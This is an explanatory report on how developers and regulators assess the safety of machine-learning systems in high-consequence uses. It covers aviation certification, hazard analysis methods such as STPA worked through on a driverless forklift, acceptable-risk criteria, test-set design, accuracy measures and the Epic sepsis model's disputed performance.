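# How companies evaluate the safety of AI in high-consequence applications

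## High-consequence uses of AI and what a safety evaluation must show

An application of artificial intelligence is high-consequence if its failure can cause death, serious injury, or severe financial, environmental or public loss. Driverless cars, diagnostic software, cockpit equipment, reactor controls and bank payment systems can all qualify. The organisations that build such systems (developers) and those that use them (deployers) have to judge whether the systems are safe enough, before release and for as long as they run.

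Engineers had good methods for this judgement long before machine learning. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025), written by a committee of US engineers and computer scientists, gives the passenger jet as an example. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. The committee examined how such methods fare when part of the system is a machine-learning model, which is software whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written instructions. Its findings describe the field at the end of 2024 and cover only physical harm to people, property and the environment. They therefore don't cover banking, although much of the reasoning applies there too.

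### Five cases

For driving, the committee gives the example of a car that drives itself only on freeways, in daylight and good weather. The car has to detect when those conditions no longer hold. It can get its position from satellite navigation, but it needs a camera and a learned model to recognise fog. If the model misses the fog, the car keeps driving itself in conditions its makers ruled out.

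A hospital may buy an imaging model trained on scans from a university hospital. If the hospital buying it mainly treats military veterans or rural patients, illnesses that were rare in the training data may be common among its patients, and the model will make more mistakes. The National Academies committee describes this as a frequent problem.

The aviation case is a real product. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, built a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The risk is low for a high-consequence application. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the company deliberately chose a function of low criticality, where the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm.

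Suppose a nuclear power station uses a model to estimate coolant temperature from several sensors and advise operators when to reduce power. If the model wrongly estimates that the temperature is normal, it could delay a shutdown. Or suppose a bank uses a model to block fraudulent payments. Missed fraud lets thieves empty accounts, but blocking legitimate payments could freeze thousands of customers' wages on the same morning.

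### Basic terms

- A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A car that is approaching an occupied crossing without having detected the pedestrian is in such a state, even if the pedestrian steps back in time.
- Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A reactor meltdown is rare and catastrophic while car crashes are frequent and mostly moderate, and both count as serious risks.
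- The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. For the freeway car, it is freeways in daylight and good weather.
- Verification means checking that a system meets its written requirements. If the requirements call for an imaging model to find 95% of tumours wider than one centimetre, verification measures that share on scans with known diagnoses.
- Validation means checking that a system that meets its requirements also does what is needed in real use. The same imaging model would fail validation if most of the tumours that doctors need to catch were smaller than one centimetre.
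- Distribution shift is a difference between the data behind a model's training or testing and the data it meets in use. A stop-sign detector trained on clear photographs meets it in the first snowstorm.

The meaning of "validation" varies between fields, which causes confusion. According to a 2023 survey by Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 uses the word for confirming that the specification has been met, which is close to what others call verification. Machine-learning engineers use it for the data they hold back to tune a model.

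### Why a learned component defeats parts of ordinary assurance

In conventional aviation software, an engineer writes a requirement as a "shall" statement, a programmer writes code to satisfy it, and the team records which code implements which requirement. Testers then run tests until they have exercised all of the program's structure. Code that the tests never run, or that the team can't trace to a requirement, is a sign that something is wrong.

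Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, describe the problems with applying this routine to a neural network. The intended behaviour emerges from training, so much of it never appears in a "shall" statement. The network consists of numerical weights that no human can read, and an engineer cannot identify the weights that implement a given requirement. Coverage also stops being informative, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test case can yield 100% coverage.

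Training data takes the place of the written specification, and the National Academies committee stresses that this specification is always incomplete. Nobody can collect every possible camera image paired with every possible laser scan. Developers have to assume that the model behaves smoothly between its training examples, so that an input between two known cases gets an answer between their two answers. There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. In one well-known attack, a change too small for a person to notice made an image classifier label a school bus as an ostrich. A model can also learn to rely on the wrong feature. Engineers found that a system for telling bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence for bears.

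Once its developer has fixed the weights, an ordinary trained network returns the same output for the same input. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) plans to begin with such frozen models and turn later to models that keep learning in service. Even a frozen network is difficult to evaluate because no person wrote the rule it follows, so no one can read that rule and check it against what was intended.

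EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, wrote in a concept paper of March 2024 that existing assurance methods "are not adapted to cover learning processes". To fill the gap, it proposed "learning assurance", which is planned, systematic work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on new data. The agency also said it would at first refuse learned components at the two highest levels of criticality for airborne equipment.

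The methods for meeting these objectives are less settled than the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) finds no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods to use, and lists tracing the operating domain down to the individual neural network as a key unsolved problem. An international aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324, should eventually help. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected a first version, limited to the less critical functions, in mid-2026, but the *WG-114* web page of the EUROCAE working group drafting the standard still lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

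### The model and the system around it

A tester evaluates a model by feeding it inputs with known answers and counting the errors. An evaluation of the whole system must also cover the sensors that supply the inputs, the software and hardware that act on the outputs, the people involved, and whatever takes over when something goes wrong.

Testing AI models alone can rank the systems that use them in the wrong order of safety. For example, a factory robot's arm might take half a second to stop, while its model recognises every worker who enters the camera's view. If the camera covers only the last half-metre before the arm's reach, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses that strip in about 0.3 seconds, and the arm is still moving when they arrive. A second robot has the same arm and camera but a model that misses one worker in twenty. It also has a laser scanner, independent of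 the model, that cuts the power whenever anything comes within two metres. The second robot is much safer with respect to this hazard, even though its model is worse.

Safety engineers need the surrounding system because models on their own are not nearly accurate enough. The National Academies committee compares the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier, from a 2019 paper, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which it gives as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. However, the classifier's accuracy is measured per image, while the baseline, as Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues define it, is a rate of dangerous failures per hour of operation, equal to one in roughly 114,000 years. A camera taking 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 images an hour, and most errors in single images do no harm because later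 images correct them. The gap is therefore impossible to calculate from a benchmark score, although it is certainly enormous.

Extra sensors can help a self-driving car miss fewer obstacles. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same obstacle only one time in a million. Heavy rain may degrade both at once, which makes joint misses more common. Another way to reduce misses is to have the model output its uncertainty, so that the car slows down and gathers more images when the uncertainty is high.

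A more radical arrangement puts a simple, conventionally engineered runtime monitor around the model. The monitor checks each output against fixed limits and switches the system to a safe state if the output falls outside them. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues describe how the monitor then becomes the safety function, so the model itself does not have to meet the safety standard. They also warn that too many false alarms can create new hazards elsewhere in the system, and that people who supervise such systems have limited attention and reaction time. Some monitors, like the fog detector in the freeway car, are themselves partly learned and add their own errors.

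Medical imaging software commonly advises a practitioner, who remains responsible for the patient. The National Academies committee considers this reliance on a human fallback out of line with most safety-critical practice, in which a system must be proven to comply without human intervention before it is deployed.

The distinction matters even more for AI agents, which plan, use other software and act over many steps. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents' failures often arise from the way planner, memory, tools and users interact, so showing that each part works does not show that the whole system does. Of the 262 papers it maps, 105 mainly concern how agents behave and only 14 concern whether test results stay valid over time.

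### Four claims of rising strength

Companies use the word "safe" for claims that differ greatly in strength, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest safety claim a company can make is that it saw no failures in its tests. A complete log that records the system version, the test conditions and the number of trials is enough to support this claim. The claim doesn't cover other conditions, and a company can make it true by testing very little.

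A company tells readers more by stating that its system passed a defined test suite. This requires someone to set the cases and pass marks beforehand and keep the cases out of the training data. The National Academies committee recommends dividing the operating domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and requiring lower error rates where an error would do more harm. It also recommends that a separate team write the test requirements and collect the test data, and that some tests alter backgrounds and other irrelevant details. Such tests would have exposed the system's reliance on the snow behind the bears. The value of the result depends on how complete the catalogue is, because scenarios left out of it go untested.

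The claim that a system will rarely fail in use is a prediction, and supporting it requires statistics. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so 30,000 trials without a failure support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below one in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, so nobody demonstrates such a rate by testing alone.

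The arithmetic also assumes that the trials resemble future use. To estimate how well a system detects unfamiliar objects, engineers test it on objects they kept out of the training data. The committee found that this estimate holds only if those objects are typical of the unfamiliar ones the system will meet in use, which nobody can check before deployment. A claim that failures are rare therefore also needs evidence from live operation.

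The strongest safety claim is that a system cannot fail in a particular way, and no number of successful tests can establish it. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues identify two ways to do so: a mathematical proof that covers every possible input, or a monitor that blocks every unsafe output while the system runs. Both require an exact statement of what counts as unsafe. The rule "the arm never moves while the gate is open" is exact, and a switch that cuts the power can enforce it, as long as the switch works. "The car never overlooks a pedestrian" is harder to state exactly because no one knows how to define, in terms of pixels, when an image contains a pedestrian. Existing proofs for image models cover narrow properties, such as resistance to pixel changes below a set size, and the methods do not scale to large networks.

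This certainty applies only to the failure that has been ruled out. A robot that cannot move while its gate is open may still drop a heavy part on someone outside the gate, and proof against the first failure cannot be used to estimate how often others will occur.

### From hazard analysis to live monitoring

According to the National Academies committee, engineers usually start by identifying the hazards and their causes, estimating the likelihood and severity of each, and devising safeguards. They turn the safeguards into written safety requirements and build the system to meet them. They then verify and validate the system, and maintain and monitor it in service. They document the whole process, often in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

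Machine learning adds work at almost every stage. The requirements must state how much training data each model needs and what variety the data must contain. Developers can estimate the amount by training on growing samples and plotting how accuracy improves. When the system encounters something new after release, such as an unfamiliar type of vehicle, the team has to collect examples, retrain the model and test it again. At a webinar about the committee's work, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, said that this cycle takes organisational processes as well as automated ones (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

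The developer does most of the early work, since it knows the design and holds the training data. The deployer knows where the system will be used. A hospital, for example, can compare its own patients with those in the training data, train its staff and report errors, none of which a distant developer can do well. An independent assessor from outside the development team reviews the evidence and looks for what the developer overlooked. The regulator sets the legal requirements and, in some sectors, decides whether the product may enter service.

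Collins's altitude adviser is one example of the exchange between developer and regulator. The company sent the FAA a paper describing the network and its operating domain, the training data and procedure, and test results against the requirements. The two then agreed in writing on what evidence would demonstrate compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the network was not treated more leniently because it was only one part of a larger piece of software.

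The FAA generally gets involved early in development, while the US car-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. The National Academies committee wants to move away from investigating safety after accidents and instead have manufacturers show that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used.

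## Hazard analysis and the choice of an acceptable risk

Before a company can test an AI system for safety, it has to know what could go wrong and how much risk it will accept. It identifies what could go wrong through hazard analysis, a structured search for dangerous states and their causes. An acceptance criterion is the stated condition a system must meet before its remaining risk counts as tolerable. The main methods of hazard analysis are older than modern machine learning, and some work much better than others for learned components.

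### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of the system's components. For each one, analysts write down the ways it can fail, what could cause each failure and what it would do to the whole system. A common variant, FMECA, adds ratings for severity and probability and combines them into a rank. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives the example of a water valve that dirt or corrosion can jam shut. A jam is unlikely, but it would cut off all the water, so the valve ranks very high and engineers deal with it early.

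Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) considers one failure at a time, so it misses accidents that need several failures together. It also misses accidents in which nothing fails. Thomas defines a failure as a component not operating according to its specification, and a learned component's only specification is its incomplete training data. Analysts can still list "misses a person" in the worksheet, but the cause may be a gap in the training images that inspecting the component won't reveal.

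### Fault tree analysis

A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event down to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1961 to find combinations of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. In an early example, a hot water tank bursts if the relief valve fails to lift and the heating also fails to shut off. The heating fails to shut off if the temperature sensor, the controller or the gas valve fails. An AND gate joins the two conditions at the top of the tree, and an OR gate joins the three possible causes below.

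The finished tree shows the smallest sets of failures that are enough to cause the event. Here there are three, and all of them include the relief valve, so it deserves the most attention. The tree also gives the event's probability. If the relief valve fails on one demand in 1,000 and each of the other parts fails on one in 100, the chance of a burst is about 0.001 × 0.03, or three in 100,000.

That multiplication assumes the failures are independent. Thomas cites the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had treated two seals as a main part and its backup, until low temperature and mechanical pressure contributed to the failure of both. He also objects that the method has no systematic way of finding causes and no rule for when to stop looking. Software often appears as a single box marked "software failure", from which its developers learn very little.

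A learned detector tends to end up in a similar risk category. Engineers can at least measure how often it misses people in a test, but that rate is valid only for conditions like those of the test. Misses also come in clusters, because dim light that hides one worker from the camera will probably hide the next one too.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it for systems that can cause harm even when every part works as specified. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The software met its requirements, which did not mention the false signals.

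The method has four steps.

1. The analysts list the losses that matter to the people affected, and the system-level hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe to withhold it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
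4. They look for reasons why each unsafe command might occur, and why a correct command might not be carried out properly.

Controllers act on an internal picture of the situation, which the handbook calls a process model. Many of the causes that analysts find in the last step are ways this model can become wrong.

### A forklift worked through STPA

Leveson and Thomas demonstrate hazard analysis on an aircraft's automatic brake. The same steps apply to a hypothetical driverless forklift that shares its aisles with warehouse workers. A camera model detects people, a controller uses the detections to command the brake, and a shift supervisor can restart the forklift after a stop.

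The losses are:

- L1: death or injury of a person
- L2: damage to trucks, goods or shelving
- L3: interrupted deliveries

The hazards, with the losses each can cause, are:

- H1: the truck is too close to a person to stop in time (L1)
- H2: the truck or its load is unstable (L1, L2)
- H3: the truck is blocking an aisle or exit that people need (L1, L3)

"Brake failure" is not on the list because it is a cause, not a state of the whole system.

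Some arithmetic makes H1 exact. Suppose the truck travels at 2.5 metres per second, the brakes take hold 0.4 seconds after a person comes into view, and the truck then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 1.0 metre before braking and about 1.6 metres while braking, and stops after 1.65 seconds. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.6 metres. The model has to detect people while they are still at least 5.2 metres away, and a cautious company might require 6 metres.

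| Unsafe control action | A possible cause | Test requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not command the brake while a person is in the truck's path (H1) | The training images show people standing, and the model misses a worker kneeling by a pallet | The model detects kneeling, crouching and half-hidden people at 6 metres, in all the lighting found on site |
| The controller commands full braking while the truck is turning with a raised load (H2) | The controller receives no signal for the height of the load | The truck and load stay upright in braking tests at every permitted height, weight and turning angle |
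| The controller commands the brake too late, when a person is already within 5.2 metres (H1) | A crowded scene slows down the image processing | The delay stays below 0.4 seconds with the largest crowd likely on site |
| The controller releases the brake while a person is still in the path (H1) | The person bends down and the model loses track of them | The brake stays on while a person in front of the truck bends, kneels and turns away |

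A correct braking command can also fail to stop the truck in time. If a wet floor halves the deceleration, the stopping distance rises from 5.2 metres to about 8.8, so detection at 6 metres is no longer enough. The company has to require detection at a longer range or make the truck slow down on wet floors. The truck must also slow down at blind corners, since a worker who steps out two metres ahead is too close for any detector to help.

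The supervisor is also a controller, and restarting the truck while someone is still in front of it is an unsafe action. A likely cause is that supervisors have become used to dozens of false stops per shift and restart without looking. The company therefore needs a limit on false stops and a test with real supervisors. Measuring the model's accuracy on stored images would not have revealed these requirements.

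### What STPA misses in a learned component

The first row of the table gives the training images as a cause, but the control structure doesn't include anyone who collects or labels images, so an analyst has to think of that cause unprompted. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts and found that 29 modelled only the system in operation. None looked inside the learned component. They propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds data preparation, training and the layers of the network to the control structure. They compared it with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system, mainly by how much more of the control structure it covered. A longer list of possible causes is useful, but it doesn't show that the extra causes matter.

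The difficulty is greater when a single network turns sensor readings directly into movements, because there may be no separate brake command to analyse. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem using a drone that learned by trial and error to deliver packages in a forest. They divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and experimented to find unsafe actions in each phase. Their method calls for blocking up to half of the field of view, delaying sensor data by up to five frames and adding wind of up to 40 miles per hour. The results give limits for safe operation and suggest changes to the training. The researchers say the method can't provide formal guarantees.

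### Faults and inadequate designs in road vehicles

The car industry has separate standards for hazards caused by faults and hazards caused by inadequate design. A broken camera cable is a fault. If the camera and its software work as designed but fail to detect a pedestrian against low sun, the design is inadequate.

*Automotive safety and machine learning* (Henriksson, Borg and Englund, 2018) describes the procedure in ISO 26262, which covers faults. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how likely someone is to prevent the harm. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous development and testing. A driverless vehicle rates poorly on the likelihood of prevention because it has no driver to intervene.

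Some of the required methods are also poorly suited to neural networks. Henriksson and colleagues asked two safety experts about seven methods that needed adapting. The experts advised placing requirements on the training process and measuring how much small disturbances change a network's output.

ISO 21448 covers hazards from what *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls "correct but inadequate function". It would cover the forklift's failure to detect the kneeling worker if the forklift were a car. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers try to discover the unknown unsafe scenarios, make the known ones safe, and gather evidence that the remaining risk is below an acceptable level.

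ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI. Ordinary software inside an AI system stays under ISO 26262, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains in a case study of a model that estimates a battery's charge. For the learned parts, developers must define the range of inputs and derive safety requirements from that range, from safety analyses and from shortcomings found in operation. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 also requires developers to generate artificial rare scenarios to find gaps in the data and the model, but does not specify how to verify and measure the results.

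*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes the more serious criticism that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves but can hand control back to a driver.

The forklift shows why this conversion is hard. Suppose the company accepts one injury per million operating hours, and workers step into the truck's path 100,000 times in those hours. If one missed detection in ten leads to an injury, because the worker jumps aside in the other nine cases, the model can miss at most one person in 10,000. If half of the misses lead to an injury, it can miss at most one in 50,000. An assumption about how quickly people react therefore changes the permitted error rate fivefold.

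### Rules for an acceptable risk

Safety standards for cars commonly define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, which leaves open what is unreasonable. Waymo (2025), which runs driverless taxis, reported that its industry had no consensus on how to show that a vehicle is ready for deployment. Its own approach uses twelve criteria. Across high-consequence industries, companies mostly draw on four kinds of rule to decide what risk is acceptable.

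- A target failure rate sets a fixed limit, such as one injury per million hours. It is easy to state, although confirming a low rate can take an impractical amount of operation.
- Comparison with a competent human requires the system to do at least as well as a person who is good at the task. The car industry's "positive risk balance" is a looser version, usually a comparison with the average driver.
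- "No worse than the system replaced" uses the record of the existing system as its limit. Safety engineers know the rule by its French abbreviation, GAMAB.
- Reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than the harm it prevents.

Whether a self-driving car appears safer than human drivers depends on which drivers it is compared with and where they drive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns against using a national fatality rate, because the risk on the roads where the car will operate may be quite different. It also mentions comparing the car only with unimpaired drivers, which is a harder test because it excludes drunk drivers. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426 both use human driving as the baseline,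 but only the EU rule ties the comparison to the vehicle's operating domain.

The rules for choosing an acceptable risk can contradict each other. Suppose a warehouse's human-driven forklifts injure four people per million hours overall, but only one per million hours when careful, well-trained drivers operate them. A driverless truck that injures two people per million hours passes the "no worse than the system replaced" rule, since it halves injuries. It fails the comparison with a competent human, since its injury rate is twice as high.

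The driverless truck has no driver to injure, so both of its victims are pedestrians. The total number of victims has halved, but the risk to people on foot has doubled. A company that looks only at the total will call this an improvement, though the workers who walk the aisles could reasonably disagree.

The truck can fail ALARP even if it is safer than the system it replaces. If the company runs 100 trucks for 5,000 hours a year each, this rate means one injury a year. Suppose a laser scanner costing €2,000 per truck would last ten years and prevent half of the injuries. The company would spend €200,000 to prevent five injuries, or €40,000 each, and would struggle to argue that this cost is unreasonable.

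Averages can also hide a dangerous situation, such as one particular corner. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) therefore proposes that the vehicle meet two separate sets of criteria, one for overall statistics and one for individual scenarios.

One industry white paper defines acceptable risk as risk that is acceptable to the company developing the system and also meets legal and social criteria. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that this seems to give developers "an outsized vote".

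### What practitioners say

Between 2019 and 2021, the Driverless Futures? project interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in the UK, the US and Europe about how safe a self-driving car has to be. Two accounts of safety emerged.

On the "safety-in-numbers" view, a car is safe if its record is good. One AI researcher expected self-driving cars to become three, five and then ten times safer than human drivers, and regulators to eventually make them mandatory. Supporters of "safety-by-design" ask how a car could kill someone and what in its design prevents that. An interviewee from a large car company dismissed mileage totals because driving a hundred miles on a straight, simple road proves little.

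The two sides disagree most sharply about neural networks. One engineer argued that nobody could take personal responsibility for approving a network whose decisions they couldn't explain. An AI specialist replied that people accept vaccines on statistical evidence without understanding how they work. The vaccine comparison works as long as the trial resembles later use, so it is weaker for a car whose software, roads and weather keep changing.

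These interviews record opinions and don't show how common each view is or what companies do. In separate workshops with 150 members of the UK public, a woman asked how she could be sure she'd be safe in a shared driverless car late at night. Crash statistics don't measure that risk, and a hazard analysis will cover it only if someone lists assault as a loss.

In a smaller study of hazard analysis itself, *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) approached 37 people and interviewed eight: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. All eight thought considering hazards was important, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. That team kept its records in spreadsheets because the company wouldn't pay for specialised software. Another interviewee had introduced a new method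 at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. A designer was typically left out of the discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title".

Interviewees said that some organisations avoid looking for hazards because they fear being held liable later for having known about them. The same fear affected the study, as two participants asked to see the questions in advance to make sure they were allowed to answer.

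Interviews with eight people recruited through personal contacts can't show how common any of this is. The sample also mixed a safety lead at a large autonomous vehicle company with people from ordinary software firms and a think tank. The interviewees said that formal processes exist mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance, so these findings may be too pessimistic about the most dangerous applications.

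### Whether the methods work

Martelaro and colleagues also cite the safety researcher Andrew Rae and his co-authors, who in 2020 questioned whether some hazard analysis methods are useful, because it is unclear whether and how practitioners use them. Companies seem to carry out these analyses mainly because regulations require it, so widespread use is poor evidence that the analyses prevent accidents.

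Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. As advocates of the method, they are hardly neutral, and a count of causes doesn't measure accidents prevented. Their best evidence comes from some cases in which analysts weren't told that the system they were studying had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. The claim about cost is more doubtful. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which also favours STPA, calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and proposes using language models to help.

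Another reply is that companies can combine methods. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend this for developers of very general AI. They encourage using STPA and suspect that fault trees alone are too simple for catastrophic risks. Combining methods makes sense if each one reveals hazards that the others don't, but companies would still lack evidence that the methods reduce harm.

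Companies can check the hazards that an analysis identifies, but not the ones that the analysts never thought of. If the analysis suggests that the forklift's model could miss kneeling workers, the company can check whether it does and fix the defect before anyone gets hurt.

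## Testing on recorded cases and with human users

The developer of the forklift's model can check whether it misses kneeling workers by running it on recorded images of them and counting the misses. Testing on recorded cases endangers nobody, and the developer can reuse the same cases for each new version of the model. However, this tests only the model. If a person acts on the model's output, the company also has to test how well the person and the model perform together.

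### Building a test set

A test set has to cover the operating domain. For the forklift, testers could divide the domain into five levels of lighting, four postures, five distances and three kinds of clothing. That gives 300 combinations, or 30,000 images at 100 per combination, and each further condition multiplies the total. Testers therefore have to choose, and they can use the hazard analysis to decide which combinations need more images, such as kneeling workers in dim light.

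Keeping test cases out of the training data can be difficult. If a hospital randomly sets aside a fifth of its scans for testing, scans of the same patient may end up in both groups, and the model can score well by recognising the patient. Splitting the data by patient prevents this. Splitting by hospital or date is stricter because it also tests how well the model performs on images from different scanners or on later patients.

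Each case needs a label, which is the answer that testers count as correct. Labels can be hard to agree on. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The study applied three established definitions of sepsis to the same 198,494 hospital visits. Of these, 5,832 visits met one definition, 3,881 met another and 2,366 met the third.

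Finally, the test set needs enough rare cases and enough cases from each group of patients. Only one of the 1,397 obstetric admissions in that study met even the broadest definition of sepsis. One case is too few to show how well the software detects sepsis around childbirth, however large the whole study is. The usual remedy is to collect extra cases from small groups.

### Why teams struggle to specify their data

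*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who develop machine learning for critical uses, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. One interviewee's team had agreed to collect data in varying weather, then found that nobody could say what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Six of the ten described a lack of requirements for the variety of the data or of criteria for its completeness, without which a team can't tell when it has collected enough.

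Some teams chose data by unwritten habits. Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One pointed out that ISO 26262 limits hardware faults per hour but gives no failure rates for software. The interviews predate ISO/PAS 8800, under which developers define a range of inputs, but that range still doesn't specify how many snowy images to collect.

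Researchers also held group interviews with 19 specialists at five companies working on perception systems for cars. They could often derive how accurate a detector had to be from what the car had to do. It was much harder to decide how precisely an annotator must draw the box around a pedestrian, since that depends on how the software uses the box. Unusual scenes also confuse annotators, who disagree, for example, about which lane a car is in while it is changing lanes. Some customers demanded accuracy that their own images couldn't support.

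Both studies recruited partly through company contacts, so they can't show how common these problems are. They do explain why a company may have a precise safety target but only a vague idea of the data needed to test it.

### Measures of accuracy

A single accuracy figure hides the difference between missed cases and false alarms, so testers use several measures. In medical terms:

- Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the system raises an alarm.
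- Specificity is the share of healthy patients for whom it raises no alarm.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are right.
- Calibration is the match between predicted risks and what happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk, about 300 of them turn out to be ill.

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 patients, of whom 2% are ill.

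| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| No alarm | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 alarms, about 16%, are correct. This share is called the positive predictive value. For a system with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, when a share *q* of patients are ill, it equals *sq* / (*sq* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*)). If 20% of the patients were ill, 69% of the same system's alarms would be correct.

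Results can mislead when a test set has a larger share of ill patients than the hospital where the system will be used. If half of the test patients are ill and 90% of the alarms in the test are right, the hospital may expect the same on its wards, but a smaller share of alarms will be right there because fewer of the patients are ill. Testers have to recalculate the figure using the share of ill patients at the place of use.

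Many systems produce a score, and the hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also causes more false alarms. To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

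An AUROC can look good because many of the patients are easy to classify. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits, under the definition of sepsis used to train the model. About 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, whom doctors presumably worry about more, the AUROC was only 0.75.

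Every measure is also uncertain when the test has few cases. A system that detects 95 of 100 ill patients has a measured sensitivity of 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to 98%, so the system could be missing anywhere from one ill patient in fifty to one in nine. If it detects 950 of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 93.5% to 96%. If only ten of those patients belong to a minority group and the system detects all ten, the interval for that group still runs from 69% to 100%.

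These intervals assume that the cases are independent. A hundred images of 20 people contain less information than one image each of 100 people, so the true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show when people appear more than once. The intervals also don't account for wrong labels, and a larger sample from the same source won't fix this.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested the model on nearly 40,000 stays at the university's own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

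The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap. Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and the disagreement was about definitions. The difference matters a lot to hospitals because an alarm is of little use once treatment has begun.

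The model raised an alarm for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay. Staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one case. The model also missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports published AUROCs for this first version from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. Researchers from three universities found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*), which are probably the hospitals that need its warnings most.

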